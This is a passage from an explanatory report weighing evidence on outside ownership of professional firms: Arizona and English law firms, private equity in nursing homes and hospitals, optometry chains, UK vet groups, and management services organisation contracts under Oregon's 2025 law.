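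LawNext summed up the study as finding "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm", a phrase that supporters of the reforms have since repeated. Engstrom and colleagues went further in their abstract, writing that "consumer harm remains minimal". The data support LawNext's claim about evidence much better than the abstract's claim about harm. David Freeman Engstrom himself said in Legal Talk Network's *New Data on Arizona and Utah's Innovations After 5 Years* (2025) that the studies had shown a lack of complaints, but "that's different from whether there was consumer harm".

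The Arizona evidence in the second study is especially thin because it consists of published disciplinary orders, which appear only after somebody complains and the State Bar investigates and wins its case. The number of licensed firms had also grown by 64 in the year before the count, so nearly half had barely had time to finish an injury case, let alone face discipline over one. Lucy Ricca, who co-wrote both studies, was also the first director of the Utah office that ran the pilot and still sat on its executive committee in 2022.

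Bell, an ethics lawyer who sits on Arizona's licensing committee but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the stronger claim that complaints per lawyer are "markedly lower" at firms with outside owners than at traditional ones. That would be useful evidence, but Bell refers readers to the State Bar's annual reports without giving the figures.

English complaints data cover far more firms. By 2022 England had more than 1,600 alternative business structures, about a tenth of the regulated market. Figures from the Solicitors Regulation Authority and from the Legal Ombudsman, which handles clients' complaints, suggest little or no difference between these firms and conventional ones. Most were existing firms that had converted, so one would expect them to resemble conventional firms if little had changed except their shareholders. Saavedra Teuton's *One Small Step and a Giant Leap* cites a 2017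 article by Jayne Reardon reporting that disciplinary complaints against lawyers in England and Australia had stayed level or fallen since the reforms. This is good evidence against the most dire predictions, but weaker evidence about investor-owned firms, because it covers lawyers in general.

### What a reporter found in Arizona

In February 2026 *The Arizona Republic*, a Phoenix newspaper, published a series by Laura Gersony that described the programme very differently. She interviewed clients, read court records and looked at how individual firms did business. According to LawNext, she found more than a dozen licence holders whom clients or officials had accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The Washington Times put the share of licence holders facing such accusations at 10%.

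Alabama prosecutors were investigating an Arizona-licensed firm's connection to what they called a deceptive scheme that "commoditized" car accident victims. A woman in Texas accused another firm of flooding her phone with illegal automated calls and messages, and later settled. A federal judge in California said a third firm had misled authors into leaving a class-action settlement so that the firm could make a "quick buck".

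At least half of the licence holders did business outside Arizona, and only a tenth emphasised the state in their marketing. Some worked much like call centres, finding clients through advertising and passing them to lawyers elsewhere. Joe Gorga, a reality television star who is not a lawyer, owns an injury firm that advertises nationwide. Gersony also found that several members of the committee that vets applicants were paid to advise firms on their applications. In an interview for Arizona PBS's *Scrutiny grows over Arizona's non-lawyer-owned law firms* (2026), she called these failures of implementation "stunning oversights".

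Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, defended the programme and said that any reform has drawbacks as well as benefits. She rejected the suggestion that the court should police firms more closely. "It's unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time," she told the newspaper, adding that the court lacked the capacity. Her reply damages the case for the system, which relies on supervision to replace an ownership ban. She did say, though, that some firms' use of their licences made her uncomfortable.

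Bell argues that a few bad firms are no reason to restrict the others, and that when regulators act against misconduct, the system is working. But by the time of the series, regulators had only mildly disciplined two firms, and a third was at risk of losing its licence. The people who confronted the firms in Alabama, Texas and California were prosecutors, a private individual and a judge.

Arizona tightened its rules in March 2026. The articles cannot have been the only reason, because Brazil (2026), in *ACJA 7-209*, posted the proposal for the court's licensing staff on 17 January, before the series appeared. The changes add no new limit on what an owner may do to influence a lawyer's advice.

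### How few complaints and real harm can coexist

The Stanford researchers and the newspaper could both be right, mainly because most clients cannot tell when a lawyer has served them badly. When Kestrel ordered Alder's lawyers to settle 300 cases, the clients lost $3 million between them, but each client saw only a cheque for $20,000. If none of them complained, Alder would have a perfect record in the Stanford data.

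Engstrom expects much of the harm from newer kinds of legal service to be of this quiet sort, such as a software tool that steers slightly too many people into bankruptcy when they could have fought a debt claim. Utah's office planned to collect data that might catch such errors, but he told Legal Talk Network that it never had the resources. The low complaint count therefore comes from a regulator that, according to a supporter, could not check properly for this kind of harm.

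Clients in other states are also less likely to appear in Arizona's records. An Alabama driver who feels cheated may not know that Arizona licensed the firm, and may call a local prosecutor or sue in a local court. At least half the firms work in other states, so a count of Arizona's disciplinary orders could miss many of the people affected.

Gersony's method has the opposite weakness. A reporter who looks for mistreated clients will find some in any large group of law firms, and some accusations may be false. Natalie Knowlton, another of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had "yet to see any data" on whether clients suffer harm more often at these firms than at others. That is a fair objection to the series, but it applies equally to claims that the firms are safe. Lawyer-owned injury firms also advertise heavily, and neither the newspaper nor the researchers measured how often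 those firms' clients have similar disputes.

The two accounts also emphasise different firms. Stanford's totals include estate planners, tax advisers and family lawyers. Gersony found the worst behaviour among injury and mass-claim firms, where the Stanford researchers had also noticed investors concentrating. The evidence suggests that outside ownership has not caused widespread, visible harm, and that Arizona has supervised its riskiest firms poorly.

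### Two English failures

The collapse of Axiom Ince often comes up in arguments about English regulation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority shut the firm down in October 2023 after discovering that more than £60 million of clients' money was missing. A solicitor controlled the firm. In the pharmacy case, the European judges relied on the fact that a professional owner can lose the right to practise. This solicitor could have lost his, and the money still went missing. The case is therefore evidence of weak supervision, not of harm by outside owners.

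SSB Group, a Sheffield law firm, failed in January 2024. It had brought thousands of claims over faulty cavity wall insulation and told clients they would pay nothing if they lost, but many then received demands for the other side's legal costs. The firm had borrowed heavily to pay for its cases, but borrowing does not make a lender an owner, and law firms can borrow even under a strict ownership ban. SSB's failure would count against outside ownership only if a shareholder from outside the profession had influenced how it chose or ran those claims, and the debts alone do not establish that.

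### Other states close their borders

Several states have opposed outside ownership without waiting for better evidence. California enacted a law in October 2025, effective January 2026, that bars lawyers from sharing fees with firms that nonlawyers own. In January 2024, a Texas commission voted against a pilot that would have allowed outside ownership only for limited services to people on low incomes. A 2025 Texas ethics opinion concluded that lawyers there may not practise with a firm that nonlawyers own.

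Illinois followed with a law that bans fee sharing with alternative business structures from other states, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*. The law also tries to restrict law firms' use of management services organisations, which run the business side of a practice. In Colorado, a bill to keep out firms like Arizona's was advancing with bipartisan support in April 2026.

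A ban on fee sharing directly threatens firms that advertise nationally. For example, an Arizona firm finds an injured person in Los Angeles, refers the case to a California lawyer and takes part of the fee. If the lawyer is not allowed to share the fee, the firm has little reason to find the client.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Trial Lawyers Association both backed that state's bill, although their members usually face each other in court. Their agreement is weak evidence that outside owners harm clients, because both groups had other reasons to support the bill. Businesses expect better-funded injury firms to bring more claims against them, and local trial lawyers would have to compete with those firms for clients.

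California and Texas acted before the newspaper series, when the best-known study reported hardly any harm. Officials there, like the European judges, considered the risk of harm reason enough to act. Some other states have been more open to change. Washington State's supreme court approved a pilot. Akers reported in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms* that Tennessee's court kept its ban on 2 October 2026 but left room to reconsider.

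### Did owners change lawyers' advice?

Ownership bans exist to protect independent professional judgment, but the research provides very little evidence about it. Stanford researchers found that 134 of Arizona's 136 firms employ lawyers to serve clients, and LawNext presents this as an answer to critics who fear for lawyers' independence. But Alder employs lawyers too. The critics worry about who can put pressure on those lawyers, and counting the firms that employ lawyers doesn't measure that.

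Critics of the English reforms had predicted that commercial influence would distort legal advice. Engstrom and colleagues write that this does not appear to have happened, citing a client satisfaction survey and complaints data. The survey found that 84% of clients were satisfied, but it covered the whole regulated sector, including firms owned only by lawyers. Complaints would reveal interference only if clients could recognise it.

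Legal scholars have offered arguments where data are missing. *Crossing the Rubicon*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that conflicting duties can complicate key moments in resolving a case when nonlawyers own the firm. It argues that the greater danger comes from private equity firms that buy law firms, marketers, claim aggregators and medical clinics and combine them into one business. Such an owner could profit from a client at several points, and some of those profits might depend on the lawyer's advice. This is a good reason to look for interference, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

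Arizona's half-yearly compliance audits are unlikely to show how clients have fared, because they check a firm's policies rather than the advice its clients receive. The order licensing KPMG requires a written report of each audit, but the firm itself keeps the report.

A direct test would compare settlements of similar claims before and after an investor bought into a firm, and compare those with settlements at firms that remained owned by lawyers. Researchers would need the date and amount of each settlement, and would have to account for the possibility that investors choose firms that already settle quickly. The biggest obstacle is that most settlements are confidential.

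It is unclear what such a study would find. The investor in the settlement example wants cash early and will accept less to get it. But a small firm that is short of money may settle early for the same reason, and an investor's capital could let it pay for experts and hold out for trial. Lauren Zelt, who runs a group that campaigns against lawsuit abuse, told The Washington Times that outside capital leads firms to drive up settlement values. If she is right, defendants pay more and the clients may be better off. Neither the Stanford studies nor the English evaluations compare settlements, so they do not show which effect is stronger. Researchers in health care have had an easier time because insurers record each patient's treatment.

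## What does outside ownership do to care in medicine and other professions?

Much of the best evidence on outside ownership in health care comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Medicare records the hospital and nursing-home stays it pays for, so researchers can compare how patients fared before and after an investor bought a facility.

Nearly all of this research concerns private equity, which is only one kind of outside owner. A private equity firm raises a fund from investors and buys companies, largely with borrowed money that each company then has to repay. The firm's managers typically receive 20% of the profit and usually sell a company after three to seven years. Charities, family businesses and publicly traded companies have different incentives, so the results may not apply to them.

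The health-care studies also do not test an ownership ban directly, because they rarely compare investors with professionals who own their workplace. The largest study covers only for-profit nursing homes, so it shows what changed when private equity replaced another for-profit owner.

### Separating the owner's effect from other changes

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a private equity firm buys a hospital, and the rate of bad falls there rises from 20 to 26 per 10,000 patients. The new owner may not be to blame for the whole increase, since patients everywhere may have become frailer. At similar hospitals that kept their owners, the rate rose from 22 to 24 over the same years. Researchers using this method assume that the first hospital's rate would also have risen by two without the sale, and they attribute the other four falls per 10,000 patients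 to the new owner.

The two groups' rates can start at different levels, but they must have moved in parallel before the sale, so researchers check whether they did. This check cannot rule out every other explanation. A buyer may have picked a hospital because it expected something there to change, or the hospital may have begun to admit different patients after the sale.

### Nursing homes

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. They compared these homes with other for-profit ones, using records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for a short stay, usually to recover after hospital treatment. About one in six patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

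A simple difference-in-differences comparison showed that the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, or about 2% of the average rate. But after a purchase, homes also admitted fewer people with dementia or depression, and the new patients needed less help with daily tasks. Healthier patients should have lowered the death rate, so the comparison probably understated the harm.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. They measured how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to any other. In the half of patients who lived relatively closer to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% in the other half. The two halves were otherwise very similar in age, sex and illness.

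Suppose that deaths in the first half were 0.4 percentage points higher. Because of location, only an extra 20 in every 100 of these patients went to a private equity home. Those 20 must account for all the additional deaths, so their risk must have been 2 points higher (0.4 divided by 0.20). The real calculation, which also adjusts for the home, the region, the year and the patient's illnesses, found that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 points, or 11% of the average.

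Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The same calculation with the simple 0.3-point estimate would give only about 3,400, so the estimated harm depends heavily on whether distance is a fair stand-in for random assignment. The evidence that it is is good but not conclusive. The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for local incomes and poverty, and they found little or no effect when they tested false, earlier sale dates. They could not rule out that people who live near nursing homes owned by private equity differ in ways the records miss.

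The effect also varied widely between patients. Relative to their usual risk, healthier patients had a larger increase in deaths (about 14%) than sicker ones (about 8%). The researchers' model suggests that the patients least inclined to choose a private equity home might have done slightly better in one.

Staffing may explain part of the harm. After a purchase, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who help patients move, wash and avoid infections, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, who have more training, worked about 10% more. Medicare checks whether a home has enough registered nurses, so the owners may have cut the staff whom regulators watched less closely. However, Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the cuts would raise deaths by only about 0.25 percentage points. Either private equity harmed patients in other ways too, or the 2-point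 estimate is too high.

The homes' finances changed much more than their staffing. Interest payments more than tripled, and rent rose by about 77%, because owners often sell a home's building and make the home lease it back. For example, the private equity firm Carlyle bought HCR ManorCare, a large chain, in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to pay rent on them. ManorCare could not keep up with its rent and interest, and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

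Other studies of nursing homes are more favourable to private equity. Gupta and colleagues discuss a study of five chains in Ohio, by Sean Huang and John Bowblis, that found little evidence of worse care for long-term residents but did not examine deaths. Two other studies found that private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ashvin Gandhi and colleagues found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it elsewhere. These results make it unlikely that private equity harms patients in every home, but they do not contradict the finding on deaths among short-stay patients, because none of these studies measured those deaths over the same period.

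### Hospitals

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, studied harm that patients suffered in hospital, such as falls and infections. They compared about 660,000 stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals, from up to three years before each purchase to three years after.

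Such harm rose by 25% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others. Falls rose by 27%, and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines. The absolute increase in harm was small, at 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays, or about one more in every 2,200. Hospitals had no financial reason to exaggerate these numbers, because Medicare pays less to those that do badly on them.

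The rate of infection after surgery doubled at the purchased hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, while at the comparison hospitals it fell from 17.5 to 12.6. The difference between the two changes is 15.7, or 16.0 after adjusting for the patients' characteristics. But relatively few patients had the relevant operations, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 34, so the increase could be due to chance.

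Deaths in these hospitals fell slightly compared with the others. This may be because the purchased hospitals were admitting somewhat younger patients and transferring more people elsewhere, and a patient who dies after a transfer does not count as a death at the first hospital. Thirty days after discharge, there was no clear difference in deaths. Kannan and colleagues warn that private equity firms do not choose hospitals at random, so the study cannot prove that the new owners caused the harm.

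Kannan then led a second study, published in September 2025, on emergency departments and intensive care. It covered about a million emergency visits at 49 purchased hospitals and 6.2 million at 293 others, according to HealthDay (2025). Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the purchased hospitals had seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits than the comparison predicted, a 13% increase from a starting rate of 52. These hospitals had cut salary spending by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care.

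Deaths rose at the purchased hospitals and fell at the others, according to Medical Economics, so the seven extra deaths partly reflect an improvement that the purchased hospitals missed. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in deaths in intensive care, despite similar cuts to salaries. Intensive care may have coped with fewer staff, or the hospitals may have sent their sickest patients elsewhere, since transfers rose most among sicker patients.

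Zirui Song, the senior researcher on both studies, told Miller that private equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt. A rise in deaths would be easier to excuse if the firms were rescuing struggling hospitals, as they often say they do.

The two studies share several researchers, use Medicare records from the same years and probably cover many of the same hospitals, so they are less independent than they look. Newer evidence is scarce. An AJMC (2026) article about the American College of Physicians' May 2026 position paper on private equity still cited these two studies.

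Even so, the hospital studies, unlike the evidence on law firms, found that harm increased even though the doctors and nurses had duties to their patients and licences to lose. The studies do not suggest that anyone ordered them to treat patients badly. The most likely explanation is that the owners cut the staff budget. The English and Arizonan rules for law firms also mostly allow owners to influence professionals' work in this way.

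### An experiment with eye tests

The best evidence against ownership bans comes from optometry, the profession that tests eyes and prescribes glasses. In the 1970s, some American states and cities banned optometrists from advertising or from working for commercial chains, while others allowed both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used these differences to test the bans' effects.

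*Effects of Restrictions on Advertising and Commercial Practice in the Professions* (Bond, Kwoka and colleagues, 1980) reports a study in which 19 interviewers posed as ordinary customers. Two colleges of optometry first examined the interviewers' eyes and taught them to recognise each part of a proper eye test. The interviewers then bought more than 400 eye tests in different cities and recorded what each optometrist did. The colleges checked the prescriptions and glasses without knowing who had supplied them.

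An eye test and glasses cost an average of $94.46 in the most restrictive cities and $70.72 in the least restrictive. The quality of care was about the same. On a scale where a test with every recommended step scores 100, optometrists averaged 58.5 in cities without chains and 61.6 in cities with them. The colleges approved 82% of prescriptions from cities without chains and 88% from cities with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chains did not recommend unnecessary glasses more often than other optometrists did.

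The similar averages conceal a difference between types of optometrist:

| Where the customer went | Average thoroughness of the eye test (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Cities without chains, all optometrists | 58.5 |
| Cities with chains, optometrists who did not advertise | 70.0 |
| Cities with chains, optometrists who advertised | 47.4 |
| Cities with chains, large chain firms | 51.6 |

The chains gave quicker and less complete tests. For example, 9% of their optometrists examined the front of the eye with a slit lamp (a kind of microscope), compared with 39% of those in the same cities who did not advertise. But despite the ban, hasty tests were about as common in restrictive cities, where customers paid more for them and had no simple way to tell which optometrists were thorough. In cities with chains, a customer who wanted a careful test could look for an optometrist who did not advertise.

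This study comes closer to testing an ownership ban than the hospital studies do, because it compares places that let commercial companies employ professionals with places that did not. Bond and colleagues concluded that their data did not support the fear that such employers lower professional standards. The FTC later estimated that the absence of chains raised prices by about 17.9%, or roughly $13 of the $24 price gap, and attributed the rest to the lack of advertising.

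Critics questioned both the data and their relevance. Haas-Wilson's *The Effect of Commercial Practice Restrictions* found problems in how the FTC and other researchers had classified cities. In 1988 the FTC voted to override many state restrictions, including those on working for corporations. In the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Moves to Overturn Eye-Care Industry Curbs*, a lawyer for the optometrists' association called the studies behind the vote "old and flawed" and said newer ones had found better quality at independent practices.

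The experiment's main limitation is that it counted the steps in each test, not the diseases optometrists missed. Its customers had only routine eyesight problems. The results are therefore stronger evidence for letting chains sell glasses than for trusting them to find a rare disease. The European judges made a similar distinction when they let Germany restrict who owns pharmacies but struck down a Greek rule for opticians.

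### British vets

In 2013, large groups owned about 10% of veterinary practices in the United Kingdom. Six groups now own more than 60%. Private equity investors own three of them (IVC, VetPartners and Medivet), two are listed on the stock exchange, and the food company Mars owns the sixth, Linnaeus. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, investigated how this change had affected prices and service.

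According to the CMA's *Summary of the final report* (2026), prices at practices that joined at least three of the groups were 9% higher after four years than expected from their earlier trend. Insurance claims, which reflect the whole bill for treating an animal, rose by 5%. The groups' customers were also less satisfied with the service and advice they received than customers of independent practices were. The CMA asked the groups for evidence that better care explained the higher prices, but found their evidence unconvincing.

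The CMA found no such price increase at practices that Linnaeus bought. This suggests that the kind of outside owner matters, although one group is not enough to tell which of its features made the difference.

Evidence on professional judgment was weaker. Some vets told the CMA that they were under pressure from sales targets, computer systems and clinical guidelines to recommend particular tests or treatments. The CMA found some support for this but did not measure how often the pressure changed a vet's advice. It also stressed that the vast majority of vets behave ethically.

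The law regulates individual vets but not the businesses that employ them. The CMA called this a serious failure, because businesses decide on staffing, equipment and the length of appointments. It decided that practices must adopt written policies that let vets give impartial advice, much as Arizona requires of law firms. It also recommended a new law to regulate veterinary businesses. According to the CMA's *Veterinary services for household pets*, its first order, in August 2026, set up a levy to pay for monitoring. Another order followed in September.

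### Pharmacies and auditors

Several European countries have opened up their pharmacy markets, but studies there have focused more on where people can buy medicines than on whether they get the right ones.

Gesundheit Österreich (2012), an Austrian public health institute, compared five countries with fairly liberal pharmacy rules and four with strict ones. Liberalisation brought new pharmacies, but these clustered in towns, and the researchers saw no improvement in rural access. The reforms often changed other rules as well as those on ownership, so these results cannot be attributed to ownership alone.

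Outside ownership can reduce competition. In Norway, only pharmacists could own pharmacies until 2001. Three chains with ties to drug wholesalers now own about 84% of them, according to EPhEU's *More about pharmacy in Norway*, though a trained pharmacist must still manage each one. The wholesalers may want their pharmacies to favour the products they supply, but the chains' market share is not evidence that this happens. Poland and Hungary have returned to stricter rules that favour pharmacist owners, according to López Vila (2023).

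There is even less evidence on whether outside investment makes audits worse, because private equity firms have only recently begun to invest in large accounting firms, and a bad audit may not come to light until the client collapses years later. The risk arises because a company pays for its own audit and may prefer a lenient one, while the shareholders and lenders who rely on the result cannot see how carefully the auditors worked.

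### What makes harm more likely

Comparing these professions suggests four conditions under which outside ownership is more dangerous. None of the studies tested all four together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported explanation is that outside ownership harms quality when customers cannot easily judge it. Nursing homes admitted about 3% more patients after private equity firms bought them, even as their official quality ratings fell, so worse care did not drive customers away. But people who buy glasses soon notice if they are wrong. Diners can also judge food for themselves, and Gupta and colleagues cite research that found restaurant quality improved after private equity purchases. Legal clients who cannot tell a fair settlement from a low one are in a position closer to that of nursing-home patients.

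Weak competition makes hidden quality worse. The clearest evidence is Gandhi's finding that private equity raised staffing only in competitive markets. But having several providers nearby is not enough. Most British pet owners can choose among at least four vet practices, yet in 2025 more than 40% of practices showed no prices online. Fewer than half of the large groups' customers knew that a group owned their practice, so some may have switched from one practice to another with the same owner.

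Debt leaves less money for care and makes it harder to turn down income. In the nursing-home study, ratings and staffing fell more at homes that had large debts and other liabilities before the purchase. This suggests that financial strain matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the money private equity firms borrow to buy a home.

Short holding periods are the most intuitive condition but have the least direct support. An owner who plans to sell in five years gains little from a reputation that takes ten years to build. Gupta and colleagues expected to find more harm when an older fund bought a nursing home, because such a fund has less time left to repay its investors. The results were in that direction but too uncertain to rule out chance. But private equity funds all have fairly short horizons, so comparing them with one another may reveal little about how they differ from a long-term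 owner.

A doctor who borrows heavily to buy a clinic and plans to sell it soon would face many of the same pressures as an outside owner. A ban on outside ownership may still help by keeping out the investors most likely to combine debt with an early sale, but it would also exclude outside owners who do neither.

The hospital studies leave out doctors' practices that private equity has bought, as the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) notes of the 2025 study. In many states investors are not supposed to own such practices, but they have found ways to control them.

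## Can investors control a practice they are not allowed to own?

An investor can collect a medical practice's profits and choose the doctor who owns it without holding any of its shares. Investors usually do this through a management services organisation (MSO), an often investor-owned company that runs the business side of a practice. Some MSOs only sell services such as billing and payroll, while others control the practice without formally owning it. Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues call MSOs the main route by which companies gain control of medical practices in *The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (2025). They cite figures showing that corporations other than hospitals now own 30% of American doctors' practices, slightly more than hospitals do.

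### How the contracts work

Rowan is a hypothetical skin clinic in a state where only doctors may own a medical practice. Kestrel, the investment company from the Alder example, wants to buy it but legally cannot. Morgan Lewis' *A Friendly Guide to Private Equity Acquisitions of Physician Practices* describes deal lawyers' standard solution. Kestrel sets up a management services organization (MSO), Rowan Management, to buy the clinic's non-medical parts.

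Rowan Management pays the clinic's four owners $12 million for the equipment, the lease and the brand name, and takes over the receptionists and billing clerks. The clinic keeps its doctors, licences, patient records and contracts with insurers. PitchBook's *Understanding US Private Equity Healthcare Provider Transactions* describes this division as normal. Three of the owners then give up their shares, leaving Dr Moreno as the sole owner. In many such deals, the management company chooses the sole owner, known as a "friendly" doctor, who may be the company's own chief medical officer.

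Dr Moreno signs a management contract that obliges Rowan to buy its business services from Rowan Management for twenty years. These can include accounting, marketing, computing, supplies and office space, according to MedCity News (2024). Rowan pays $4 million a year for them. Its revenue of $10 million now goes to different people:

| Use of Rowan's revenue | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
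| Doctors' pay | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Nurses, medicines and insurance | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Offices, equipment and administration | $2.5 million | $2.5 million, which Rowan Management pays out of its fee |
| Profit | $1.5 million to the four doctors | $1.5 million to Rowan Management, also out of its fee |

Rowan now breaks even every year, and Kestrel receives the profit without owning the practice. Laws against health-care fraud give both sides a reason to keep the fee close to the market value of the services, but the value of running an entire clinic is hard to estimate. Kestrel's $1.5 million is a 12.5% return on its $12 million investment. If it wants 25%, as in the settlement example, it has a reason to push for more patients per doctor and then for a higher fee.

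Loans strengthen Rowan Management's position. The American Medical Association's *Investment model checklist* (2019) warns doctors that investors often advance money to a practice, even to cover the management fee, and treat it as debt. Suppose insurers cut their rates and Rowan's revenue falls to $9.7 million. Rowan still owes the full fee, so it borrows the missing $300,000 from Rowan Management at 10% interest. After a second year like this, it owes $630,000. To stop the debt from growing, Dr Moreno may employ fewer nurses or book shorter appointments without anyone ordering her to.

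The share-transfer agreement gives Kestrel the most control. Such agreements typically bar the doctor from selling the shares without the MSO's consent, and may also let the MSO make the doctor transfer them to a successor the MSO chooses. Offit Kurman, a law firm that advises on these deals, writes that the MSO gets "near-complete control over any change in ownership". In this example, Rowan Management can require Dr Moreno to sell all her shares to another doctor for $100.

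The last contracts bind the doctors who might object. A non-compete clause stops them from leaving to open a clinic across the street, where their patients could follow them. A non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause stops them from telling outsiders why they left. Together, the contracts change who can dismiss whom:

| Who might lose their position | Who can dismiss them on paper | Who can dismiss them in practice |
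|---|---|---|
| A doctor at Rowan | Dr Moreno | Rowan Management, because it can replace Dr Moreno if she refuses |
| Dr Moreno, as owner | Nobody, because she holds all the shares | Rowan Management, under the transfer agreement |
| Rowan Management | Dr Moreno, if it seriously breaks the contract | Nobody at Rowan, because Dr Moreno would lose her shares first |

When Kestrel held 60% of Alder, an English regulator had to approve Kestrel as an owner and could later force it to sell. Kestrel owns no shares in Rowan, so a law about who may own the shares gives a regulator no reason to examine Kestrel.

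Investors used this power at a fertility practice in California. According to Becker's ASC's *3 cases redrawing the lines of physician contracting* (2026), an MSO backed by private equity bought a 51% stake in 2019 under an arrangement meant to keep the medical practice in doctors' hands. The investors later told the doctor who owned the practice to dismiss two colleagues. One resigned, and the owner refused to dismiss the other. The investors ended the owner's consulting contract and invoked their right to replace him. In March 2024 a Los Angeles court ruled that the arrangement broke California's ban on the corporate practice of medicine. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) reports that the court objected to the investors' ability to move the practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing".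 The case was on appeal in mid-2026.

Doctors often have good reasons to sign. Rooke-Ley and colleagues mention help with paperwork, money for technology, higher payments from insurers and a large payout at retirement. They concede that researchers have barely studied the effects of MSOs. The evidence of harm comes from studies of private equity ownership more broadly, so it does not show which contracts cause harm, or whether an MSO that only handles billing causes any.

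### Lawyers and accountants use the same method

In January 2026 Dudley DeBosier, a Louisiana injury firm, announced a deal in which its lawyers keep the law firm while Orion Legal, a company backed by private equity, buys the technology, billing, marketing and other business functions. Orion hopes to build a national chain of injury practices, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Private Equity Is Coming for Law Firms* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte, a large corporate law firm, has planned a similar split, according to Holland & Knight's *McDermott's Private Equity Plan Could Test Long-Standing Bans on Outside Funding* (2026).

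An MSO has less power over a law firm than over Rowan. Lawyers do not sign non-compete clauses, so partners who dislike the MSO can leave and their clients can follow. Shulga's *Private Equity Investment in Law Firms* lists the lack of non-competes as a problem for investors. The ban on sharing legal fees also limits how the MSO can charge. Under a Texas ethics opinion, the fee generally cannot be a percentage of the firm's revenue, according to Holland & Knight (2025). It must be a flat monthly sum, the cost of the services plus a margin, or something else that does not depend directly on revenue or on the profit from particular cases. Holland & Knight's *Ethics Guidance Lags Private Equity's Interest in Legal Field* (2026) reports that most other states had issued no formal guidance by February 2026.

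A flat fee gives the MSO no direct stake in any single case. But the firm must pay the fee every month, even when no case has brought in money, and a firm short of cash can raise some by settling a case.

Litigation funding can have the same effect without an MSO. A funder pays for lawsuits in return for money from the winnings. It may contract with the client for a share of the recovery, which is not a legal fee, or lend to the law firm and take repayment from the firm's future fees.

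Suppose the lawyers own all of Alder and have 300 cases. Settling them now would bring the firm $3 million in fees, while waiting two years for trial would bring an expected $4.5 million. Without debt, Alder gains $1.5 million by waiting. Now suppose it owes a funder $2.8 million at 25% a year, repayable when the cases end. If Alder settles now, it keeps $200,000. If it waits, the debt grows to $4.375 million and Alder keeps $125,000. The lawyers now earn more by advising their clients to settle, even though no outsider owns a share or has asked for anything. The funder earns 25% a year either way, so it may not want the cases to end early.

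The effect depends on the size and terms of the loan. At the same interest rate, Alder would still keep more by waiting if it owed less than about $2.67 million. The funder's money may also help clients hold out for a better offer.

*How To Prep As Private Equity Starts Investing In Law Firms* (Malerba and Manning, 2026) notes that accounting firms have adopted similar models. The accountants keep a firm that does only audits, and investors buy an advisory firm that does the tax and consulting work. The advisory firm can also supply the audit firm with staff, offices and software for a fee, much as Rowan Management supplies Rowan.

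The investors then own no part of the audit firm but still have a financial interest in its decisions. Suppose a family-owned manufacturer pays the audit firm $1 million for its audit and the investors' firm $3 million for tax advice. If the auditors refuse to approve the accounts, the manufacturer may take both contracts elsewhere, and the investors' firm would lose three times as much revenue as the audit firm. The investors have no vote on the audit, but they may control the staff and software the auditors need for future audits.

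### What Oregon and California banned

Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which the governor signed in June 2025, restricts management contracts as well as share ownership. The Oregon Legislature amended it the same month in *House Bill 3410* (2025). Neither an MSO nor its owners, managers, employees or contractors may hold a majority of the shares in a practice the MSO manages. This rules out the usual arrangement, in which a friendly doctor owns the practice while working for the MSO. The MSO also may not vote the practice's shares, pay its dividends or finance the purchase of a majority stake.

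The MSO may not control the sale or transfer of the shares either, except after certain events, such as the owner's death, the loss of a medical licence or a breach of the management contract. Rowan Management could therefore no longer replace Dr Moreno for refusing to dismiss a colleague, but it might still be able to do so if the practice stopped paying the management fee.

Oregon also bans "de facto control" that affects doctors' decisions or the quality of care. An MSO has this control if it has the final say over matters such as hiring, pay, schedules, staffing levels, time with patients, billing policy or contracts with insurers. It may still advise the practice on its business.

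Oregon voids most non-compete clauses for doctors and nurse practitioners, with exceptions such as for doctors who own at least 1.5% of the business. An MSO cannot enforce non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses against doctors who still work under it. Such clauses can be valid after a doctor has left, but they cannot stop the doctor from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the authorities in good faith. A doctor or practice that loses money because an MSO breaks the control rules can sue the MSO and may win punitive damages.

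Elliott, Watkins and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, count Oregon's restrictions among the strictest in the country. But the restrictions exempt hospitals and nursing homes, and the rules on shares and control do not apply to existing MSOs and practices until 2029.

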